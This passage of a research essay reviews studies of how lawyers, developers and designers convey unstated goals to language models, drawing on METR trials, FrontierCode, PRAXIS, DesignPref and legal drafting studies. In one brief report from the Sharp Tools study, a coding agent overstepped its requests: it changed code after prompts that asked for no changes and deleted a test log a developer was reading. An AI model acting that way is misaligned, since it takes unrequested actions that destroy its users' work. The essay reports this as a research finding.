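| Best of many samples | 8.5 | 1.5, loss in the model's response |
| Her original | 10.0 | 1.5, limit of the model's ability |

With these numbers, the steerability gap is 3.5 points and the producibility gap is 1.5. More than half of the steerability gap would come from things the lawyer could have said but didn't.

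The estimates would be rough. A few hundred drafts may not include the model's best, so the test could underestimate its ability. The test could also count some of the lawyer's difficulty in stating her goal as the model's failure to follow her checklist. If she can't describe the right tone, it won't be on the checklist, but judges may still pick a draft that happens to have it. To check for this, an editor could correct only the checklist items that the model missed. If the score rose from 7.0 to 7.4, failure to follow the list would explain 0.4 points of the loss, and the other 1.1 would come from something else, such as qualities the list left out.

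Memorised targets would distort the results. If the clause is online, the model may have seen it in training, so researchers should use unpublished work and check whether the model can complete the clause from its opening words. The lawyer may also remember her own wording and dictate it. Using clauses she wrote longer ago would reduce that risk, and comparing her prompts with the original would show where she had done so. That seems better than banning words she would normally use.

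The expert's goal may have changed since she wrote the clause. The signed version may also contain concessions she never wanted, so her own first draft would be a better target. Researchers could slip the original in among the clauses she scores. If she gives it only a 7, it no longer represents what she wants, and they should drop it or analyse it separately. Even then, the test would reveal little about goals that are still forming, because she had already finished the work once.

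Judges will also disagree. Other lawyers can judge whether a clause is competent, but only she knows whether it is what she wanted, so the researchers should report her scores separately and have her score some clauses twice. They would also need one set of judges to pick the best sample and another to score it, since the sample ranked first among several hundred will be there partly because its judge was generous. Suppose scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 2 points and independent errors. With ten clauses per condition, the standard error of a difference between two conditions would be about 0.9 points, too large to measure a 1.5-point loss with any confidence. With 50 clauses, it would be 0.4 points.

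## Evidence from code

An experienced programmer working on her own project is in much the same position as the lawyer. She knows a lot about it that nobody has written down, and she could do the work herself. If steering a model takes more of her time than the model saves, she is better off without it. The question is also easier to study in code, because tests can check part of the result and open-source maintainers decide which changes to accept.

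### Experienced developers in their own projects

METR's first trial tested whether AI saves such experts time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, and mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

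Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected to take 24% less time, and after the study they still believed they had taken 20% less. That mistake helps explain the slowdown, because AI use was optional and a developer who noticed it was slowing her down could have stopped.

Developers worked on each task until they had a change they were willing to submit, and the quality looked similar with and without AI. The model's mistakes therefore took up their time instead of making the code worse. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up output.

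Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the output was unreliable, and the model lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. High standards added to the time lost to unreliable output, because developers had to bring it up to standard, but they weren't a separate factor. One developer illustrated the unwritten knowledge with a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model had no information about what data would pass through the code, and the developer found this "very hard to give" as context.

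Of the five factors, only the models' lack of unwritten knowledge is clearly about steering. Unreliable output and trouble with large projects at least partly reflect limits on what the models could do. Familiarity can make AI less useful without making it harder to steer. Suppose prompting a model and correcting its work takes 40 minutes. A maintainer who could have written the change in 30 minutes loses 10, while a newcomer who would have needed two hours saves 80, even if the newcomer is no better at steering.

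The developers' reports fit this explanation. They were slowed down more on tasks where they rated themselves highly experienced, and one thought AI had saved three hours on an unfamiliar tool. But the trial was too small to test the factors separately, and Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. The slowdown is compatible with the Claude Code study because that study had no experts working without AI.

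### One maintainer's account

One participant, who has maintained a browser engine written in JavaScript since 2012, later wrote about his 19 tasks, nine of which allowed AI. He was most surprised by how badly the agent's work fitted in with the existing code. He asked it for large numbers of tests, and the neighbouring folders were full of examples to follow, but the models left out the link to the bug that each test covered, repeated the test's name in two places, and made up new things to test instead of reproducing the user's report.

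None of these requirements is hard to put into words, and he added them to his prompt as he went. Eventually the agent wrote three or four tests in a row that needed no changes. Then it went badly off course, and he had to start a new session and paste in the same prompt to get it working again. Since the prompt hadn't changed, the failure seems to have come from the model. It resembles the drop in performance that other researchers have measured in long conversations.

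Another of his problems had nothing to do with unstated goals. He was implementing a feature from a published web standard, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added a constant that the standard doesn't contain. Older features do have such constants, and the model kept following that pattern even when he argued with it.

He could have written a permanent file of rules for the agent but decided it wasn't worth the effort for nine tasks. Someone who used an agent every day might well decide differently, so a short trial may overstate how much effort steering takes in the long run. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, but that result concerns practice with the tool and is little evidence about the value of written rules.

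### What has changed since 2025

The 19% slowdown is no longer current. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

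Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic users were missing. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

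The returning developers provide the closest comparison over time, and their result is in the opposite direction from the first trial's. But the first trial's figure covers all 16 developers, while the later one covers only the 10 who returned, and METR calls the new data very weak evidence of how much AI now helps.

*Vibe Coding* (August 2026), a review, cites records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. These later figures are less direct evidence, since they don't come from a randomised trial or single out people who know their code well. But they suggest that some of the work has moved from writing code to checking it, and a colleague often does the checking.

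People who knew their projects deeply probably lost more time than they saved by using language models in early 2025, but probably no longer do. Time saved doesn't measure how close the model comes to what they want.

### Patches that pass the tests

METR (2026) studied whether maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes automatic tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. A patch (a proposed code change) counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

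Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rate was 24 points below their automatic score, even after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

The maintainers had three main kinds of reason for rejecting patches: some didn't fix the problem, some broke code elsewhere in the project, and some worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards. The problems became less serious as the models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

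A patch that doesn't fix the problem suggests a limit on the model's ability. If the patch works but ignores a convention, the failure looks more like a steering problem, because a sentence from the maintainer might have corrected it. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors to these projects usually revise their work after a review. The study therefore measures how far models fall short when nobody steers them, not how hard they are to steer.

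### How steady a maintainer's standard is

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model would score 34 / 68, or 50%.

A maintainer could reject a previously merged patch without having changed his mind, because someone else may have merged it or the project's standards may have changed since. The maintainers also reviewed patches without the automatic checks that usually run. To measure each maintainer's consistency, METR would have had to show the same person the same patch twice.

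Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches. The maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, with around 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. So maintainers seem to have fairly precise standards for what a good patch does and much less precise standards for when it is ready to merge. If a model perfectly imitated the changes a project had accepted in the past, maintainers would still send back about a third of its patches.

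The adjustment is also imprecise. It is based on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The model in the example would then score between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

### Writing the standard down

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, is designed to grade patches as a maintainer would. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The others cover qualities such as readability and raise or lower the score of a patch that passes the blockers. The task descriptions are short, and the model has to work out the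 rest from the code and the project's general guidelines.

One task was to add a function that prints warnings and to send every warning in the project through it. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. The model failed to infer what the maintainer wanted. It could easily have sent the whole message through the function, and one more sentence in the prompt would probably have been enough to get it to do so.

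Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks, more blockers and more emphasis on requirements that a model should infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug that also exists in similar code, the model should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch in October, with 45.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in November. The share of patches that pass every blocker should be somewhat higher than these scores, because passing patches can still lose points on the other criteria.

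A low score can reflect a lack of ability or a failure to infer unstated requirements. Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.5% on version 1.1 of the benchmark and 26.3% on version 2.0, but the new version's solutions also involve 89% more lines of code, so the drop could have either cause. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the agent works autonomously on a single issue, so nobody guides the model during the test. Researchers could separate the two causes by showing the model the maintainer's criteria and letting it try again. A pass would mean the first failure came from not knowing what the maintainer wanted, while a second failure would more likely reflect a lack of ability.

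FrontierCode is also some evidence against the strongest form of the first view, because the maintainers managed to write down much of their standard, though they had to test it against examples to do so. They tried to get a good score with a deliberately lazy patch, wrote valid solutions that their criteria might wrongly reject, and wrote four solutions of different quality to see whether they would get different scores. Each task took more than 40 hours, which is probably far longer than most of the changes themselves would take, and nobody could put that much work into an everyday prompt.

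In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the project's original change, and reviewers often found rare cases that the original had missed. People seem to have worked out at least some of the standard while writing the test.

### What developers leave unsaid

Benchmarks can't show what a developer would have added during the work. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the sessions took place in early 2025. The developers dropped four issues for unrelated reasons and were satisfied with the result on 16 of the other 29.

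Kumar and colleagues recorded which prompts contained knowledge from the developer's experience with the project rather than from the issue description or an error message. One developer, for instance, told the agent that the team didn't usually set an upper bound, apparently on a software version. Such knowledge appeared in 49% of prompts asking for new code and 65% of prompts asking for revisions. Among developers in managerial roles, the figures were 45% and 75%. This suggests people often remember a team habit only when they see code that breaks it.

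Some of what developers knew never reached the agent. In one session, the agent's test run seemed to be taking a long time, and the developer knew from experience that the tests were failing. Instead of stopping the agent to explain, the developer worked on the problem by hand until the agent detected the failure. The developer could easily have typed "the tests are failing", but it would have been much harder to explain beforehand how long a run should take and when to start worrying.

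Developers resolved 14 of the 22 issues (64%) where they gave the agent expert knowledge, compared with two of the seven (29%) where they didn't. The second group is so small that two more successes would have raised its rate to 57%. Developers may also have had more to say about issues they understood well, which would have been easier to resolve anyway.

The agent also did things nobody had asked for, such as changing code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't requested changes. While one developer was reading a test log, it ran new tests and deleted the log. It could have avoided this without knowing anything about the project. Another developer said of a fix, "it works, but its not really what I want", which is close to the lawyer's complaint about her first draft.

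### Knowledge the agent doesn't know it lacks

These developers could see when the agent had missed something. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent has to notice by itself. In one example, the agent had to write a function that sets up a system for searching documents and answering questions about them. It had all the existing code that the correct solution depends on. The function ran without an error but failed every test, because the agent had broken two unwritten rules that other components rely on.

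The system compares questions with documents by turning both into lists of numbers, and this project first adds some standard wording to each question. The first contract was that the documents need the same wording, or the comparison becomes less accurate. The agent left it out. The second contract was that the function must register its language model in a shared directory. Otherwise, other components use a default model without warning and give wrong results.

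The agent didn't look for information about either contract, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed a gap. It was in a similar position to the second compiler group in Naur's essay, who also had all the code. An agent that doesn't suspect a gap has no reason to ask the user about it, which could limit how much clarifying questions help.

PRAXIS, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, has the agent practise on the project before it starts the real tasks. It works in several steps:

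- It picks functions that contain rules specific to the project or that have many connections to other functions. It removes the code inside each one and asks the agent to write it again from a description.
- It runs the original and the agent's version on the same inputs. If the results differ, the agent sees the differences and can revise its code, for up to three rounds.
- The agent turns what it learned into short notes. Each note records a rule, when it applies, the evidence for it, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
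- The system attaches the notes to a map of how functions depend on one another, and copies a note to connected functions where it seems relevant.
- When the agent later reads or edits one of those functions, the system shows it the notes automatically.

If several notes state the same rule, the system merges them and raises the confidence score. For example, two notes with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give 1 − (0.3 × 0.4), or 0.88. The formula treats the notes as independent evidence, although the same model wrote both and may have made the same mistake twice.

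Jiang and colleagues tested PRAXIS on KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from specialised projects. The practice functions were different from the test functions. All the systems in the table used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and a task counted as solved only if the code passed every test.

| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| OpenHands, the agent that PRAXIS builds on | 19.1% |
| OpenCollab, the best competing system | 27.5% |
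| PRAXIS | 32.1% |
| PRAXIS with notes from reading the code instead of practising | 27.5% |
| PRAXIS with a text search for notes instead of automatic delivery | 28.2% |

The gain from 19.1% to 32.1% is fairly good evidence that missing knowledge caused some of the failures, because the model stayed the same. Both practice and automatic delivery seem to have helped. But judging from the percentages, the test had 131 tasks, so PRAXIS beat the best competing system by only six tasks. The benefit also varied widely between models. With GPT-5.5, the share of solved tasks rose from 16.0% to 42.8%, while with Qwen3.6-Plus it rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

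PRAXIS recovered much of this knowledge by running the project's own code, so the code must have contained it in some form, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as existing only in developers' minds. A careful reader might even have worked out the first contract from the code that handles questions, which adds the standard wording. In Collins's terms, this looks more like relational knowledge than anything that resists being written down.

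The method also works much better for rules that change what a program does than for matters of taste. Two engineers sorted 75 of the notes, and only 4% were about style. The agent learns a rule through practice when breaking it changes the output, so it cannot learn from two versions that behave identically. Claude Opus 4.8's multi-line warnings would have passed a comparison of outputs because they printed the same text as the version the maintainer wanted.

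Even with the notes, the agent failed about two thirds of the tasks. No developer was there to correct it during the tests, so a sentence from someone who knew the project might have prevented some of those failures, while others might have been beyond the model whatever anyone told it.

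## Evidence from design

A coding agent can work out many of a project's unwritten rules by running the code and comparing results. This works less well for a designer's standards, because no test fails when a web page has the wrong tone. The model has to learn the goal from the designer, who can choose between drafts, describe what is wrong, point to it, or fix it herself.

### Four kinds of feedback

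Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, compared all four. They recruited 21 professional designers at a large technology company, with between two and more than 30 years' experience. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, had written web pages from short descriptions. It wrote 32 pages for each description, and an automatic scorer kept the best eight. The designers then spent 10.5 minutes on each kind of feedback, in random order:

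- For rankings, they chose the better of two pages written from the same description.
- For comments, they wrote a list of criticisms of one page.
- For sketches, they drew boxes or points on a page and attached a comment to each.
- For revisions, they edited the page themselves in design software.

This produced 1,460 annotations, where one annotation is all the feedback on a page or pair. Wu and colleagues turned each annotation into a pair of pages and treated one page as the designer's preference. For rankings, this was the page she chose, and for revisions it was her edited version. For comments and sketches, it was a version of the page that Qwen rewrote to follow her feedback.

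Judges then picked the better-designed page in each pair without knowing which one the designer preferred or what kind of feedback she had given. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the designer. The times for comments and sketches are calculated from the number that designers completed in the time they had.

| Feedback | Annotations | Time for each | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
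| Rankings | 1,063 | about 12 seconds (4.8 a minute) | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | about 1.5 minutes | 57.3% |
| Annotated sketches | 181 | about 1.2 minutes | 63.6% |
| Direct revisions | 64 | 3.45 minutes | 76.1% |

The judges were six members of the research team, who were experts in how people use computers but not independent of the study. They gave 695 ratings, which seem to have been spread about evenly over the four kinds of feedback. If so, each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points, which is small enough to rank revisions above the rest but too large to show whether sketches or comments did better.

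Designers' comments averaged 42 characters when they could mark the part of the page they meant, and 87 when they had to describe it. Designers also made more comments per page with sketches (2.7, compared with 1.9), and these tended to be more specific. A typical sketch comment was "make this text larger", while a typical written one was "the screen has poor information hierarchy".

### What the models learned

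Wu and colleagues next used each kind of feedback to train a scoring model, then used that model to train Qwen to write better pages. The same six researchers compared the results without knowing which model had produced which page. Training on sketches or revisions improved Qwen's pages. Sketches helped slightly more than revisions, perhaps because there were nearly three times as many, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training on comments or rankings did not clearly improve the pages, even though there were more than 1,000 rankings.

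The scoring model trained on 181 sketches also improved two other Qwen models. The stronger of the two then beat GPT-5, which was a leading model at the time of the test but no longer is.

The 181 sketches would probably not have been enough on their own, so expert feedback may be less efficient than this result suggests. The scoring model started from an existing model of interface quality, and about half of its training pairs had automatic labels. The existing model also improved Qwen without any designer's feedback. All four kinds of feedback had this help, so it doesn't explain why sketches did better than rankings.

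### Do revisions carry tacit knowledge best?

The judges' agreement with the designers doesn't show that designers can convey in a revision what they can't put into words. A professional who spends over three minutes fixing a page will usually leave it better by anyone's standards. If every revision had only separated overlapping blocks of text, the judges would still have agreed with the designers almost every time, even though the revisions would have conveyed no tacit knowledge.

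In the rankings, by contrast, both pages in a pair had passed the automatic filter, so few pairs contained an obviously bad page, and designers often had to choose between two flawed pages. Wu and colleagues expected low agreement for this reason. Part of the gap between 49.2% and 76.1% therefore reflects how much the pages in each pair differed in quality.

Comments were also at a disadvantage because the judges saw only what Qwen did in response to them. If a designer asked for a clearer hierarchy and Qwen made the page worse, the result counted against commenting. Wu and colleagues accept that a stronger model would probably make comments more useful. The 57.3% figure combines any loss in stating the goal with any loss in the model's response. Revisions avoided the second loss because designers made the changes themselves.

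The larger limitation is that the designers had no goals of their own. They were improving pages for imaginary products described by a model, and nobody asked them whether Qwen's rewritten pages matched what they had meant. The agreement rates measure how often two people preferred the same page. The lawyer wants a clause for an unusual client, so a correction that was exactly right for her might look worse to an outside evaluator.

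A better test would have designers comment on, annotate and revise the same page for a client they know. A current model would produce one version from the comments, one from the annotations, and one after being told only to improve the page. A week later, each designer would pick the version closest to what she had wanted, without knowing how any of them was made. Researchers need the unguided version to tell whether a comment conveyed anything beyond a request for a better page.

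Revisions let designers make changes that the model hasn't produced, an advantage that doesn't depend on the agreement rates. If a checkout page makes the total cost hard to find, one designer might highlight the total in colour and another might move it to an emptier part of the page. Either can make her change directly when revising, but when ranking she can only choose between existing pages, and perhaps none of them solves the problem.

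Rankings worked poorly in this study, but when people were trying to reproduce a target image, choosing between suggested images worked better than rewriting prompts. The results are compatible because each image choice only had to bring one picture closer to its target, while in this study a model had to learn what good design is from the choices of 21 people. A choice between two drafts may be enough to steer the next draft even if it reveals little about the reasons behind it.

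### How far designers agree

When a judge disagrees with a designer's ranking, we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the designer had a precise goal. She may have a firm taste that the judge doesn't share, or she may have chosen almost at random.

In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers judged the same 600 pairs of phone screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.25, compared with 0.41 on a similar scale for the expert judges of fiction. Agreement reached 72% for forms but was only 54% to 57% for login, camera and media player screens.

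Some of the disagreement among designers seems to come from stable differences in taste. Peng and colleagues trained a small model on 360 of each designer's judgements, and it predicted 60.2% of her other choices. A model trained on all 20 designers' judgements predicted 57.5%, despite having 20 times as much data. GPT-5 was right 57.7% of the time with no examples and 58.9% with eight of the designer's own judgements. These gains are small, and all of these models did worse than another designer, who would have agreed with her about 62% of the time. Each designer judged each pair only once, so nobody knows how often she would repeat her own choice.

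Graphic designers agree with one another about as little. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark called *TASTE*, which is unrelated to the test of research proposals with the same name. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, ranked pictures that four image models had made from the same brief. They used nine criteria, with 80 briefs for each. The average rank correlations imply that two designers preferred the same picture in 55% of pairs when judging colour harmony and in 61% when judging whether the text in the brief appeared correctly. The same calculation gives 57% for people ranking kinds of sushi and 61% for people rating films.

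Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues argue that designers share a weak common standard and don't split into camps. Their evidence is that the majority's preferences seldom formed a cycle, in which picture A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. But this doesn't rule out two camps with different but consistent tastes. Among five designers, one camp would have at least three votes, so the majority's preferences would follow that camp's ranking and wouldn't form a cycle.

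The benchmark also compares models' judgements with the majority view of five designers. The nine systems tested were open models and specialised image scorers, and none were leading commercial models. The best system agreed with the majority on 54.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A small model trained on the designers' rankings reached 61.1%.

The paper reports that a single designer agreed with the majority 74.1% of the time, but this is too high because it counts her own vote as part of the majority. People choosing at random would score about 69% on that measure. The published vote counts imply that a designer agreed with the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The best untrained system was therefore roughly six points behind a typical designer, rather than the 20 suggested by the 74.1% figure.

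### Pointing to part of a scene

Environment designers create the settings of games and films, and often need to change one part of a scene without disturbing the rest. In *GenTune* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), ten designers, half professionals and half students, described how they worked with image generators. They usually had a language model expand a short idea into a long prompt, then struggled to find the words that controlled whatever they wanted to change in the picture. "I feel like I've described exactly how to change it," one said, but the AI still didn't understand. They could also mark an area and have the software repaint it, but the new part often had the wrong lighting, style or proportions.

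GenTune lets the designer click on an object, such as a car, and shows her the part of the prompt that describes it. She then types an instruction, such as replacing the cars with a tram. The system either rewrites that part of the prompt and regenerates the whole scene from the same seed, which keeps most of it similar, or repaints only the area she selected.

In the main test, 15 professionals and five students made four edits of the kind a client might request to each of two scenes. They used GenTune for one scene and, for the other, a similar tool without GenTune's clickable labels or its new way of redrawing. With GenTune, the average time fell from 12.5 minutes to 9.2, and the average number of attempts fell from 6.8 to 5.3. Four edits need at least four attempts, so repeat attempts fell by about half, from 2.8 to 1.3. The participants also rated GenTune 1.2 points higher for effectiveness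 on a seven-point scale, but no outside judge compared the finished images. Because the two features weren't tested separately, it's unclear how much of the gain came from pointing.

These designers had the client's instructions in writing, so an unstated goal can't explain their difficulty. Much of it came from not knowing which words in the prompt matched which object in the picture. Pointing to an object helped, but it could select too much. When one designer tried to replace a single blackboard with a painting, GenTune replaced every blackboard in the scene.

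### Saying what should change, and how far

Pointing shows the model where a problem is, but the designer still has to convey what she wants there. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* why the usual words convey this poorly. "Trustworthy", for example, could call for blue, traditional lettering, or more empty space. If the page comes back with a dark background, the designer can't tell whether the model chose it to convey trustworthiness or for another reason. Her next correction then rests on a guess about how the model interpreted her last instruction, and over several rounds the page can drift from what she wanted.

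Park and colleagues collected 907 pieces of advice and example prompts from the guides to six interface generators. They sorted what users specify into four levels, from the purpose of the product down to individual components such as buttons. Their tool shows users how it has interpreted a request at each level, and then which of these choices appear in the finished page. Users felt more in control with this tool than with another system and found its results easier to interpret. These are users' impressions, and they don't show whether the finished pages were right.

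Graphic designers at the start of a project have a different problem, because they may not want any particular result yet. In *IdeaBlocks* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026), seven people with design experience tried to create a mascot with image generators. They struggled to describe the direction they wanted to explore, but their biggest problem was having no reliable way to say how far the pictures should stray from it. When they asked for "various styles", they got either near-copies or pictures with little connection to the idea.

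One participant liked the wide range of drawing styles she got when she asked for a soft cloud. She then asked for a boy sticking out of a cloud in a "soft drawing style" and got very similar pencil drawings. Her wording described the style she had seen, although she had liked the variety.

The IdeaBlocks tool lets designers set the direction and amount of variation separately. They pick a property such as image style, enter a direction such as watercolour, and move a slider from typical to atypical. Twelve people, nine of them students, spent 20 minutes with it and 20 minutes with ordinary prompts and access to ChatGPT. With IdeaBlocks they generated 2.13 times as many images, and the images were 12.5% more varied. Some of the added variety came from the slider, which is designed to produce it. Choi and colleagues chose to measure how widely people explored rather than the overall quality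 of what they made, so the results don't show that anyone got closer to a design they wanted.

Some researchers think designers should rely less on words. In *Design Generative AI for Practitioners*, Peng, Mackay and Koch (2026) argue that prompts make visual thinkers reason verbally, and that designers and image generators don't share a vocabulary. For example, a designer makes a variation by changing something on purpose to see what happens, while a generator's variation may be the same request with different random noise. In one of the tools they describe, a designer can load a texture from a picture into a digital pen and paint with it, without having to name the texture. The paper reports no new trial of whether this brings designers closer to their goals.

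### The three parts of a designer's goal

Much of the disagreement among designers may come from preferences they could state but haven't. Peng and colleagues asked 13 designers in their study to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some preferred light screens and others dark ones, and some wanted a short list of options while others wanted everything in view. Most designers could state preferences like these in a few words in answer to a model's question. But the designers gave these explanations after choosing, so their explanations may be no more reliable than the shoppers' reasons for preferring one pair of stockings. A designer who says she prefers simple screens might still reject the next simple screen she sees.

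When a goal is hard to put into words, pointing helps most if the problem is in one place. It should help less with tone, which is usually spread over the whole page. In Sato's sessions with interface designers, people mostly doubted their own wording when the tone was wrong, and they couldn't have marked the tone as a single spot. The lawyer could mark one phrase that sounds hostile, but if the whole clause sounds hostile, she might do better to rewrite a sentence as an example. The revisions in the study by Wu and colleagues suggest that other people can often see the improvement in such a rewrite, but they don't show that a model could apply it to the rest of the clause.

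A designer whose goal is still forming may welcome changes she didn't ask for, as Schön's architecture teacher did when he noticed unplanned effects in his own sketch. One user of GenTune added a tram to a street and was pleased that the system had also added overhead power lines. Another had planned two skylights and liked the system's suggestion to make them asymmetrical.

Once a designer has settled on a goal, the same kind of change becomes an unwanted side effect. A third designer, working on a film, had to add a giant robot to a scene whose layout the client had already approved. GenTune kept altering the layout, and the designer needed more than twenty images to add the robot.

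## Evidence from legal work

Law should be the field where experts are most likely to succeed in conveying tacit goals to a language model. Designers often struggle because they have to describe something visual in words, but a lawyer's product is already text. She also rarely starts from nothing, because her firm and her client have signed similar documents before. If she can't describe the tone she wants, she may be able to give the model an old clause that has it.

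### What a lawyer wants beyond correct law

All four of the lawyer's drafts could have been legally sound. Her target also depends on how much risk the client will take, what has happened between the two sides, how her firm writes, and what a particular reader will accept. That reader might be the vendor's counsel, a judge, or the partner who approves her work.

Her files could supply some of this, and so could a playbook, which is a written list of the terms a firm or client prefers, will accept as fallbacks, or refuses. The table gives a rough division.

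| Part of the target | What a file or playbook could supply | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Client's appetite for risk | Standing limits, such as the lowest acceptable cap | How badly the client needs this deal |
| History with the other side | Earlier drafts and the changes each side accepted | What their counsel said on the phone |
| House style | Templates, definitions and formatting rules | Very little |
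| What a judge or partner accepts | Past rulings and past edits | The reaction to something new |

Even when the file has the answer, the lawyer may not be free to share it with a language model. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) point out in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that clients can restrict the use of AI on their matters, and that firms may require a client's consent before using it with confidential information. A client's history with the other side is especially sensitive because it shows how the client negotiates. So a lawyer's prompt may lack something she remembers and could easily put into words. Collins's relational knowledge includes secrets of this kind.

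### Guessing a missing term

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested how well a reader can infer a missing term from the rest of a contract. They took real contracts and hid a negotiated term, usually one that settled what would happen if some event occurred. Readers saw the remaining text and a situation in which the missing term would matter, then predicted what the parties had agreed.

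Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did barely better, and experienced lawyers reached 59%. Language models reached 88%. The models' accuracy fell when they didn't see the contract, and their predictions shifted when the researchers rewrote other terms, so they did use the text. But Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and the rest from the wording of the particular contract.

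These results suggest that a good file can replace much of what a lawyer leaves unsaid. But while the models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, they were right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Suppose a clause leaves ten points open, and the client wants the normal answer on seven. At these rates, the model would get about nine right, and the one it missed would almost certainly be among the three where the client wants something unusual.

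Even on the unusual terms, the models did better than any group of human readers. But the lawyers in those groups had not worked on the deal, whereas a lawyer drafting for her own client knows things that appear nowhere in the contract. The readers also had an almost complete agreement, and its other terms already reflected the bargain. Early in a negotiation, the only text available may be the vendor's standard form. A model that fills a gap from that form could produce the term the vendor would have wanted.

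### Where lawyers let a model draft

*Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025) reports on a study of 22 legal professionals from several countries. They averaged 16.5 years' experience and included general counsel, associates, academics and operations staff. In sessions of 60 to 75 minutes, they described how they read and write documents and reacted to three prototype tools. All but two already used commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot.

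Many legal professionals had a model write a rough first draft, then revised it by hand. When they wanted a document written from scratch, they told the model which jurisdiction applied and which clauses to include. One complained that the drafts were wordy or too legalistic. Another found that they were sometimes so inexact that fixing them took as much effort as writing them.

Some participants worked in the opposite order. One wrote in their own style first, then had a model reformat the text to meet the required instructions. Another used AI for grammar, tone and persuasion, but not for legal substance. So at least some lawyers trust a model with tone, the part of the clause our lawyer finds hardest to describe. Polishing the tone of a finished draft may be easier because the draft already shows the model roughly how the lawyer wants to sound.

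Precedents were central to the participants' work, and 17 of the 22 compared their writing with earlier related documents often or very often. When they had no exact match, they adapted something close. One participant gave playbooks and previous documents to NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from sources the user supplies, to guide tone and content. Another, who used AI mainly to summarise documents and extract information, found that detailed prompts worked well for repetitive, high-volume matters but less well when every document was new.

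A precedent also has to suit whoever will read the result. One participant said that matching different partners' stylistic preferences was a common but difficult part of working at a firm, and thought a tool could help associates do it. Another wanted a tool that tracked which terms the other side had accepted or contested before. A firm's records could at least partly supply the information needed for both.

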